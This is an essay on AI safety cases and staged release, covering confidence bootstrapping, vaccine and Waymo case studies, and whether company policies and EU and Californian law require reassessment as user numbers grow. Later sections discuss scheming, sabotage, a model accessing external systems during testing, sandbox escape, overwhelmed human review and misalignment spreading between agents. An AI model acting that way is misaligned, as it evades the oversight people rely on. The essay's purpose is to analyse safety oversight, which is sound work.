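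Clymer and colleagues also mention making society harder to harm, for instance by using AI to find flaws in critical systems before attackers do and fix them, but they leave this approach outside their safety case. In the uplift model, it lowers *D* or the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it would protect against people running open models as well as hosted ones. A developer who relied on it would be making a deployment assumption that the people who maintain those systems will install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

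## Does growing in stages solve the problem?

A developer often can't find out how a system will fare with a large and varied public until the public is using it. The usual answer is staged release, in which a small group gets the system first and the developer admits more people only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000. A release to 200 million people at once would harm 20,000 of them. A first stage of 50,000 people would harm about five, and the developer could fix the fault before admitting more. If nobody in the first stage came to harm, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 17,000. That evidence would come from real users' questions, which tests imitate imperfectly.

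### How big can the next stage be?

Safe use of a system justifies using it more, and if that is also safe, using it still more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this cycle "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, and calculate how fast use can grow, with self-driving vehicles as their example. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case wherever the assessor has no grounds for assuming something better.

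The assessor has to state one number beforehand, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, its failure rate per demand, *q*, could be anything. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance of getting through the next *m* is at least the lowest value that this expression takes for any *q*:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

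If *q* were high, a failure would almost certainly have happened already, and if it were very low, a failure would be unlikely to happen soon. The worst *q* lies in between, and the result depends only on the ratio of *m* to *n*.

| Next stage, as a multiple of all safe use so far | *P* needed for a 90% chance of no failure | *P* needed for 95% | *P* needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
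| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the next stage is 100 times as large as everything before it, the safe record adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence, and the assessor needs to start at 89% to end up at 90%.

In one worked example, the assessor is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is close enough to zero for a small trial. The assessor wants a 90% chance of no accident at each stage, so the next stage can include up to three times as much driving as the fleet has safely done so far. One car drives for a month without an accident, then three cars drive for a month, then nine. The fleet has now driven 13 car-months safely, so the next stage can be 39 car-months, or a little over four months for nine cars.

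The first month is the riskiest because the car has no record of safe driving yet. The chance of an accident that month could be about 20%, and some of that risk falls on other road users who never agreed to the experiment. Each later stage can carry a risk of up to 10%, but the total risk can't be much above 20%, which is the chance that the car was worse than the assessor hoped.

Growth also shortens the time that a safe record covers. Suppose a record supports five times as much further use as it contains. After one safe year, a fleet of constant size could run for five more years. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the record covers only about 17 more months. If cumulative use doubles every three months, it covers just under eight, and that period doesn't get longer as safe use accumulates.

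A single failure ends the argument, because it proves that the system isn't faultless. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for a crane in a factory or an early trial of a car, but not for a mature car fleet, which will have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe. Nobody could plausibly claim that a general-purpose chatbot is faultless either. The method still works as an approximation if both the failure rate and the expected number of failures in the next stage are tiny. At one failure per billion messages, a stage of ten million messages, which ChatGPT handles in under four minutes, has an expected 0.01 failures.

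### Carrying a safe record across a change

Bootstrapping assumes that neither the system nor the mix of demands changes between stages. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter, and point out that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past safe use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) partly agree with critics who find this rule too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They would count the old record, but only as far as the assessor can defend the claim that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

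Zhao and colleagues show how much difference a little doubt about that claim makes. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. An assessor with strong prior confidence can conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe there as a human driver. The company then wants to show the same for a second city or a new version of the software.

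| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the company needs more than twice as many miles in the second city as it needed in the first. It can rule out that the second city is more dangerous only by driving there. Beyond a certain point, extra safe miles in the first city even increase the number needed in the second, because they make it more plausible that the first city was unusually easy.

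The claim of "no worse" is best supported when a change can only remove failures, such as adding an independent monitor that can stop the car. A chatbot developer who adds a filter for dangerous answers can make much the same argument, but one who replaces the model can't, because the new model may fail on questions that the old one handled well.

A record from harsher conditions also carries over well to milder ones, but staged release tends to start with the milder conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened its public service in Phoenix, which has wide roads and little rain, before it tried San Francisco. AI companies often start with their own staff and enthusiasts, who know what the system is bad at.

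### A vaccine that passed its trials

Medicine has relied on stages for decades, with small trials, then larger ones, then monitoring after approval. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In its trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and government advisers asked for monitoring.

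By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given RotaShield, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to suspend use of the vaccine. By then, infants had received about 1.5 million doses. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Researchers later agreed on a risk of roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so the trials would have contained about one extra case on average and were too small to reveal the problem.

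The infants' ages may also have mattered. The recommended schedule began at two months, but many older babies got their first dose when the vaccine came out. Simonsen and colleagues (2005) found that infants aged 90 days or more received 38% of first doses but had about 80% of the intussusception cases that followed a first dose. Part of that gap exists because intussusception is more common at that age even without any vaccine.

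The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines had to run far larger trials. RotaTeq's enrolled about 68,000 infants and Rotarix's about 63,000, half of them on a placebo. In neither trial did vaccinated infants have more intussusception than those on the placebo. Monitoring after approval detected between one and five extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had fewer than two extra cases. Doctors still use both vaccines because they prevent far more harm than they cause.

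So even trials more than four times the size of RotaShield's missed a risk that wider use revealed. The monitoring worked because a blocked bowel puts a baby in hospital, usually within two weeks of the dose. The vaccine also stayed the same while the evidence came in, and doctors could immediately stop giving it.

### Waymo's growing fleet

Early in 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with no human driver. Its March 2026 update covered 170 million miles, and its latest figures, up to June 2026, cover 271.3 million. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

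The total hides large differences in how much is known about each city. These crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82 million | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21 million | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 2 | 0 |

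Waymo's cars have driven so few miles in Atlanta that, even if they were exactly as dangerous there as human drivers, they would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crashes. Waymo can therefore report 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta without having strong evidence that its cars are safer there. Minor injuries are much more common, and the Atlanta data already show a large reduction in them. A claim about serious injuries in Atlanta still has to rely on evidence from the older cities, so it depends on how sure Waymo is that Atlanta is no worse.

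The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only just started and the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two measures differ, but a developer could not have drawn a reliable conclusion about Austin from its first few months.

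Waymo relies on a safety case, not mileage alone, to decide whether its cars are ready, and it describes its crash data as a check after the fact. It also holds a formal safety review, with set acceptance criteria, before it deploys. In a new city, it usually starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries its own employees without a driver, and only then opens to the public.

New types of road raise the same difficulty as new cities. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, where the company began carrying the public in November 2025, so its main comparison provides little evidence about freeway driving. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model fast and slow driving separately, both at intersections and between them, because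 the risk differs. An overall crash rate averages over such conditions, so it can change when a company adds a new one.

### What the early miles left out

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted around 20 such incidents since the start of the school year. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not have appeared in any comparison of crash rates. The district knew about them because its buses carry cameras. Waymo had updated the software in November, but the district reported more incidents afterward. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

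A large fleet often meets situations that a single car rarely does, such as a school bus letting children off. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 rides would have come up about 15 times that month.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different problem. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. The checks had made the early stages safer but became a bottleneck when many cars needed them at once, which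 years of isolated dead lights would never have revealed.

Outsiders would find it hard to track this kind of growth across the industry. IIHS found that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for the other companies. IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the current system too weak to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

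### Can chatbots and agents grow this way?

For failures that somebody notices at once, chatbots suit staged release better than vaccines or cars do. At four billion messages a day, a new model that handled 1% of ChatGPT's traffic would produce 40 million replies daily. If nobody found a particular failure in one day's replies, and somebody would have noticed it if it had occurred, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 13 million. A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw open weights once it has released them.

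Who is in the 1% matters a great deal. A random sample of current users is a good guide to what will happen when all of them get the model next week, but a poor guide to how people who join next year will use it. A stage of volunteers, paying customers or people in a single country is worse, because whole groups may arrive only when the product opens to everyone. Exposure and the operational profile then change on the same day, and the earlier stages provide no evidence about the newcomers. The pharmacy chain could partly avoid this by recruiting a few hundred teenagers, with their parents' consent, for an early and closely supervised stage.

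Many of a chatbot's failures are also hard to see. A baby with a blocked bowel is taken to a doctor who knows about the vaccine, but someone who has slowly come to believe a conspiracy theory may give the chatbot a thumbs-up. Each stage must last long enough for slow harm to appear. The GPT-4o update reached everybody within two days, so its rollout could not have revealed harm that takes a month to develop. Longer stages would help only if the model stayed the same, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. Harm that took six months to appear would show up two or three versions later, and researchers would struggle to say which version had caused it.

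A small stage reveals even less about harms that grow faster than use. If total harm is proportional to the square of the number of users, a stage with 1% of the eventual users causes only 0.01% of the harm of full deployment, and the developer will probably not notice it.

An early stage without failures is also weak evidence of safety when a single failure would be intolerable. If one user in ten million is able and willing to attempt a catastrophe, a stage with a million users has a 90% chance of including no such person. The developer would then see no catastrophic failures, even though no real attacker had tested its safeguards. Staging does limit the danger while the group is small, but the developer needs red-teaming and other evidence to justify admitting the next hundred million users.

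Some failures by agents, which carry out tasks using tools, are easier to notice because a deleted file or an unexpected payment leaves a trace. They can also be harder to undo, since withdrawing the model doesn't restore the file. Staged release worked as intended when OpenAI caught its long-running model taking unwanted actions during internal use. But an AI company's staff may give an agent quite different tasks and permissions than a small business would, so internal use without such failures would have been weaker evidence that the model was safe for other users than these failures were that it was unsafe.

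Anthropic's recent releases met some of the conditions for staging and not others. Anthropic can learn from the vetted organisations that use Mythos what a model does when experts use it, but not how many anonymous users will try to get past Fable's safeguards, because those users arrive only with the public release. Anthropic was able to reverse the release of Fable 5 when the export controls came in June. But Fable 5 returned on July 1 and Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, so Fable 5 had only about four months of uninterrupted public use before a newer model arrived. To count those months as evidence for Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have to argue that the new model is no worse. For misuse, that is harder to argue when the new model is more capable, because anyone who gets past its safeguards gets more help.

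## Do published safety arguments and rules say when growth requires a new assessment?

Staged release protects people only if something makes the developer stop and check between stages. Safety arguments, company policies and laws now contain many requirements for such checks, but most wouldn't apply if a model gained ten times as many users while the software, its features and its terms of access stayed the same. Developers mostly have to reassess a model when it becomes more capable, when they modify it, after a serious incident or on a fixed date. User numbers do matter in European law, but mainly for deciding which services and models the rules cover.

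### What Google meant by "internal deployment"

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Their argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be as good at avoiding detection as the stealthiest humans. It would also need a basic understanding of its own situation.
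2. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which is enough, because the harm requires both.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found that the safety case needed a much clearer account of who would use the model, even though inability claims depend less on users than most other safety claims do.

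DeepMind limited the safety case to "internal deployment" but didn't fully specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it would be used in one laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Wider use could also make mistakes more harmful. An AI researcher's faulty code might ruin an experiment, while faulty code in Chrome or Android could reach a large share of the world's computers and phones.

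The answer also affects the first step of DeepMind's argument, which is that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues reply that people have caused enormous damage without hiding anything. Their examples include the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 and Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code in 2012, sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion they use to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. A company that gives a model access to more of its products gives it more chances to cause an accident of this kind.

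Oversight can also fail if AI models produce more work than people can realistically review, which Barrett and colleagues warn may happen. Suppose 500 engineers each spend an hour a day checking code, and their colleagues submit 1,000 changes a day. Each change gets half an hour of attention. If AI agents raise the total to 10,000 changes, each gets three minutes, and a model could get a harmful change approved with far less stealth. The claim that this requires exceptional stealth would then be false, even though the model is no more capable than before.

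DeepMind has a rule about how long its test results last. If a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below it too. The reviewers object that DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the case, because those abilities also make a model more useful. They ask for a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

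Such a sub-argument would help if a later model became better at scheming, but it would help less if Google gave the same model to another 100,000 employees, because the model might behave as before. The description of the setting that the reviewers separately requested would cover that increase in users if it included who the users were and how much work the model did for them.

These criticisms apply most strongly if Google relied on the safety case to approve a deployment. The reviewers couldn't establish whether it did or whether the case was only research. A loose definition of "internal deployment" would matter less in research. They also praise the case for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing frontier models.

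Their review took six people about a day a week for three months. ChatGPT recently gained 200 million users in two months, so a three-month review of a public product could be out of date before it was finished.

### Use inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report considered use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both inside and outside the company, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would apply to future models within a stated scope, so a new model didn't automatically require a new argument.

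Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Two are closely related to growth in public use.

Claim 4 is that the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. Context-dependent misalignment means that a model pursues harmful aims only in certain situations. Growth can undermine Claim 4 because rare situations occur more often when a product is heavily used, and because expected harm is added up across all uses.

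According to Claim 5.4, known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to lead to catastrophe through external usage than through internal usage, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent such a catastrophe. There are good reasons to expect more danger inside the company, where a model may be able to reach training code or the files that define other models. But the comparison also depends on how much the model is used internally and externally.

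Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of internal use carries 1,000 times the risk of an hour of external use, and that there is 100 times as much external use. Internal use then accounts for ten times as much risk as external use. If external use grows tenfold and nothing changes inside the company, the two risks become equal, so the comparison no longer holds. The total risk also rises by 82%.

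Neither claim includes a number of users or conversations. Anthropic gives about one page of the report to Claim 5.4 and about six to the claim that it can mitigate reversible threats from internal use. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". In AI research, "scale" usually refers to the size of a model and its training, so this is probably not a warning about user numbers.

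Internal use can grow quickly too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic describes the model as "heavily used", which would still be accurate if that use grew tenfold.

Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), so each report stays current for a limited time. The August report covers the period up to July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5. At ChatGPT's recent rate of growth, a product would gain 300 to 600 million users between two reports. Claude may be growing at a quite different rate, but because the schedule is based on dates, the interval between reports would be the same.

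Between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models. So incidents can change the conclusion of a scheduled report even if nobody set a limit in advance.

The report also disclosed that contractors' conversations had gone without the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but they didn't cover contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million conversations average about 400,000 a day. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public, which may have reduced the danger. But a claim that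 the classifiers covered everyone who used the models would have been false for eleven months, and counting public users wouldn't have revealed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the misalignment argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, more public users would have added little catastrophic risk in July 2026, but that reassurance will weaken as models improve.

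### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A safety case can be necessary before a model has any public users. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into full safety cases, but doesn't yet expect the rigour found in aviation or nuclear power.

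According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, the documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, and several senior leaders each have the power to stop the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

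That is an explicit trigger, and it acts faster than a scheduled review. But it responds to something going wrong, and the guidelines cover training, which the number of ChatGPT users doesn't directly affect. The amount of training activity still matters, because each practice session gives a model another chance to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

One of the rules partly accounts for growth. OpenAI wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If training grows until staff can't keep up with these alerts, the run will pause, so nobody has to predict how many sessions would be too many. But the rule wouldn't help with escapes that the monitor misses, and staff could satisfy it by acknowledging alerts without investigating them.

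OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards among the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. A model's users change when it moves from one stage to the next, but a public product can grow from a million users to a billion while staying in external deployment.

### Rules that count users

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets a threshold based on the number of users. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population, must assess the systemic risks of their services once the European Commission designates them. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Services must publish their user numbers every six months, so outsiders can see which ones are approaching the threshold.

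A service must carry out a first assessment when it crosses the threshold, but reaching 100 million or 200 million users does not trigger another. The annual review could take such growth into account. The law also applies only to services that count as platforms or search engines, and whether chatbots do is open to argument. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but ChatGPT does much more than search.

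The EU AI Act instead counts users to help decide which general-purpose models have "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models using criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered end-users and the model's reach in the European market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on that market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

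Growth can therefore bring a small model under the rules. But the most capable models usually exceed the training threshold from the start, so their user numbers don't affect whether the Act covers them.

### When the EU expects an update

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter comes closer than the Act to requiring a new assessment after growth. A developer has to report why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues requested a similar sub-argument from DeepMind.

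The code requires a developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include serious incidents, more capable models, and a material change in how people use a model or build it into other systems. The code also lists the number of users as a possible source of risk and suggests user access as one basis for deciding when to run additional tests.

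Tenfold growth could well count as a material change in use, but the code gives no number. A developer that considered growth irrelevant to its argument could decide that no update was necessary. The date-based rule might not require one either. Developers generally update reports on their most capable models every six months, but they may skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (what its setting enables it to do, such as using tools) haven't changed. A developer could argue that a larger audience changes none of these.

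OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets European and Californian requirements. It applies to covered models after external deployment and, for some risks, to internal use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations with other software increase its risk. Growth among existing users is not an explicit trigger in Blockport's account.

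### New and modified models in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law requires large developers to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, but it doesn't define the term.

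Developers define deployment differently for different purposes. Buhl and colleagues use the word for releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks, so it is natural to treat a release to a new group as a new deployment. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but its reporting rule depends on whether the model is new or substantially modified. Adding users doesn't modify a model, so tenfold growth wouldn't by itself require a new report.

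The law does take account of a company's size, since its strictest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue tends to rise with use, but a free product can gain millions of users without earning much. These developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and, by default, send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The reviews and summaries are chances to notice growth, though the summaries don't cover use by the public.

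SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition leaves out deaths that occur one at a time, however many there are, as do the FN-curves that regulators use for large accidents.

### What companies promise

Company safety policies rely heavily on capability thresholds. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level for cyberattacks before it has any customers, for example by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

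Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had assessed, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective training compute. It also required one when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Neither condition depended on the number of customers.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is broader in that it covers significant changes in an existing model's deployment conditions that make the old safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding major features. Growth could fit the general wording, but it resembles none of the examples.

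OpenAI has since had to change that policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. By August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the framework. This incident, which involved a small number of testers, had a more immediate effect than the addition of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users.

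The main kinds of trigger respond differently to growth:

| Trigger | Example | Effect of ten times as many users on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI halts development at its "Critical" level | None, unless users reveal an ability that testers missed |
| Modification | California requires a report on a substantially modified model | None |
| Incident | OpenAI pauses training after a model accesses external systems | Incidents become more likely, but the review comes after one has happened |
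| Date | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | The next report can consider growth, if its authors look for it |
| Number of users | The Digital Services Act applies at 45 million monthly users in the EU | Crossing the threshold leads to a first assessment and then annual ones |
| Kind of users | OpenAI uses different safeguards for internal and external deployment | None if the product is already public |

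### Is capability the better trigger?

Developers have good reasons to prefer capability thresholds. They can test a model's capabilities before release, but they can only guess how many users it will have next year. If a model can't cause a catastrophe or help anyone cause one, adding users makes little difference to that risk. Jurkovic and colleagues judge that limited capabilities explain most of the low risk from the models of July 2026, which supports this view for those models.

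User numbers can also be misleading. Once anybody can open a free account, the next hundred million users may include few attackers who didn't already have access, so a fixed user threshold could trigger an expensive review when the risk has barely changed. A developer also may not know how many people use a product that another company has built on its model, and it can't reliably count the users of open weights.

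But capability can be hard to measure too. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI sped it up, as SiliconANGLE describes it. Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached the threshold, though it expressed less confidence in that judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Measuring a doubling in the pace of research requires estimating how fast it would have gone without AI. Counting active accounts is much easier, although it overcounts people who have more than one.

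Once a model gains a dangerous ability, its safety case has to rely on claims that are more sensitive to growth in use, such as claims about safeguards and monitoring. Crossing a capability threshold is therefore a reason to start watching use more closely.

The amount of use could affect how likely models are to have harmful goals. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI agent could pass a harmful long-term goal to other agents through context they share, such as notes about a task. Redwood considers this quite unlikely with current models, but the most plausible way for them to become consistently adversarial.

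An invented example shows why growth could matter. Suppose an affected agent's notes reach five others, each with a one in ten chance of adopting the goal. Each affected agent then passes it to an average of 0.5 others, and the problem usually dies out after affecting about two agents in all. If the company connects more agents and the notes reach 20 others, that average rises to two. The number of newly affected agents could then double at every step, reaching about 1,000 after ten steps. Testing one agent alone would give the same result in both cases.

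A user limit wouldn't capture this risk precisely, since the number of connections between agents matters more than the number of customers, but outsiders could at least check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to confidently limit the risk even over a few months. Outsiders can't easily tell whether "risk is low" has stopped being true. If the company had written "this argument holds for up to 500 million weekly users", its own announcement of 600 million would show that the argument needed reassessing.

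## How should a safety case name the assumptions that would invalidate it?

A safety case could list other deployment assumptions besides a limit on users. For each one, the developer could record which claim depends on it, how to detect that it has become false, and who would respond and how. Safety engineers have methods for most of this, but they designed few of them for a growing number of public users.

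### Writing assumptions and doubts into the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has separate boxes for the conditions an argument relies on. According to Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for diagramming software, a context box holds background information, and an assumption box holds "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The pharmacy chain could put "2,000 pharmacists use the chatbot" in a context box and "pharmacists catch real errors as often as planted ones" in an assumption box. A reviewer would then see that the chain has no evidence for the second statement. But neither box shows how the chain would find out that the statement inside was no longer true.

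The notation can also show objections, a feature that SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists among the changes in the latest version. *Dialectic Extension*, a guide to another diagramming tool, explains that a critic can add a counter-goal that challenges part of the argument. If the challenge succeeds, the author marks that part as defeated. When customers start using the pharmacy chatbot, someone could record the problem on the diagram the reviewers approved.

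Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases, asks developers to search for defeaters systematically. It puts assumptions into side claims, each attached to the step of the argument that needs it, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds, and a change in users can produce all of them:

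- **Rebutting** defeaters suggest that a claim is false. The pharmacy's safety case assumes a million questions a year, but customers ask 50 million.
- **Undermining** defeaters cast doubt on evidence. The app's records show only adult customers, but teenagers have been giving false ages.
- **Undercutting** defeaters break an inference. The chain multiplied two error rates because a pharmacist would read every answer, but customers read the answers themselves.

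Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is incomplete until the developer has either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that developers need a quick way to investigate defeaters found after deployment, starting with the most significant. Developers should be responsible for this work. If customers start using a chatbot meant for pharmacists, the top claim is unsupported until the developer addresses the change in users.

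### A form for each doubt

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, and that some published ones amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form. The right-hand column below shows how the pharmacy chain might fill it in.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for teenagers using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | USERS-03, untested group, contextual, version 1, 3 March, open |
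| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | "At most one answer in 100,000 is dangerous"; no test covered teenagers; found in a sample of questions |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | Teenagers ask 2% of questions; assumes the sample is typical; high |
| Who? | People's expertise, automated tools | A children's pharmacist; a classifier that estimates age |
| When? | Triggering event, frequency, phase | Launch of the customer app; continuous; in operation |
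| Where? | Component, operational context | The dosing model; questions that no pharmacist sees |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability, limitations, residual risks | Monthly samples and 6,000 new tests; some teenagers will still pass as adults |
| Comments | Notes | The children's pharmacist wants a lower age limit |

Gohar and colleagues drew 16 requirements for the card from 46 papers. They then filled in cards for a drone and a molecular program (a circuit built from DNA), and published twelve more covering seven systems. The drone's safety argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but its card records that combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share.

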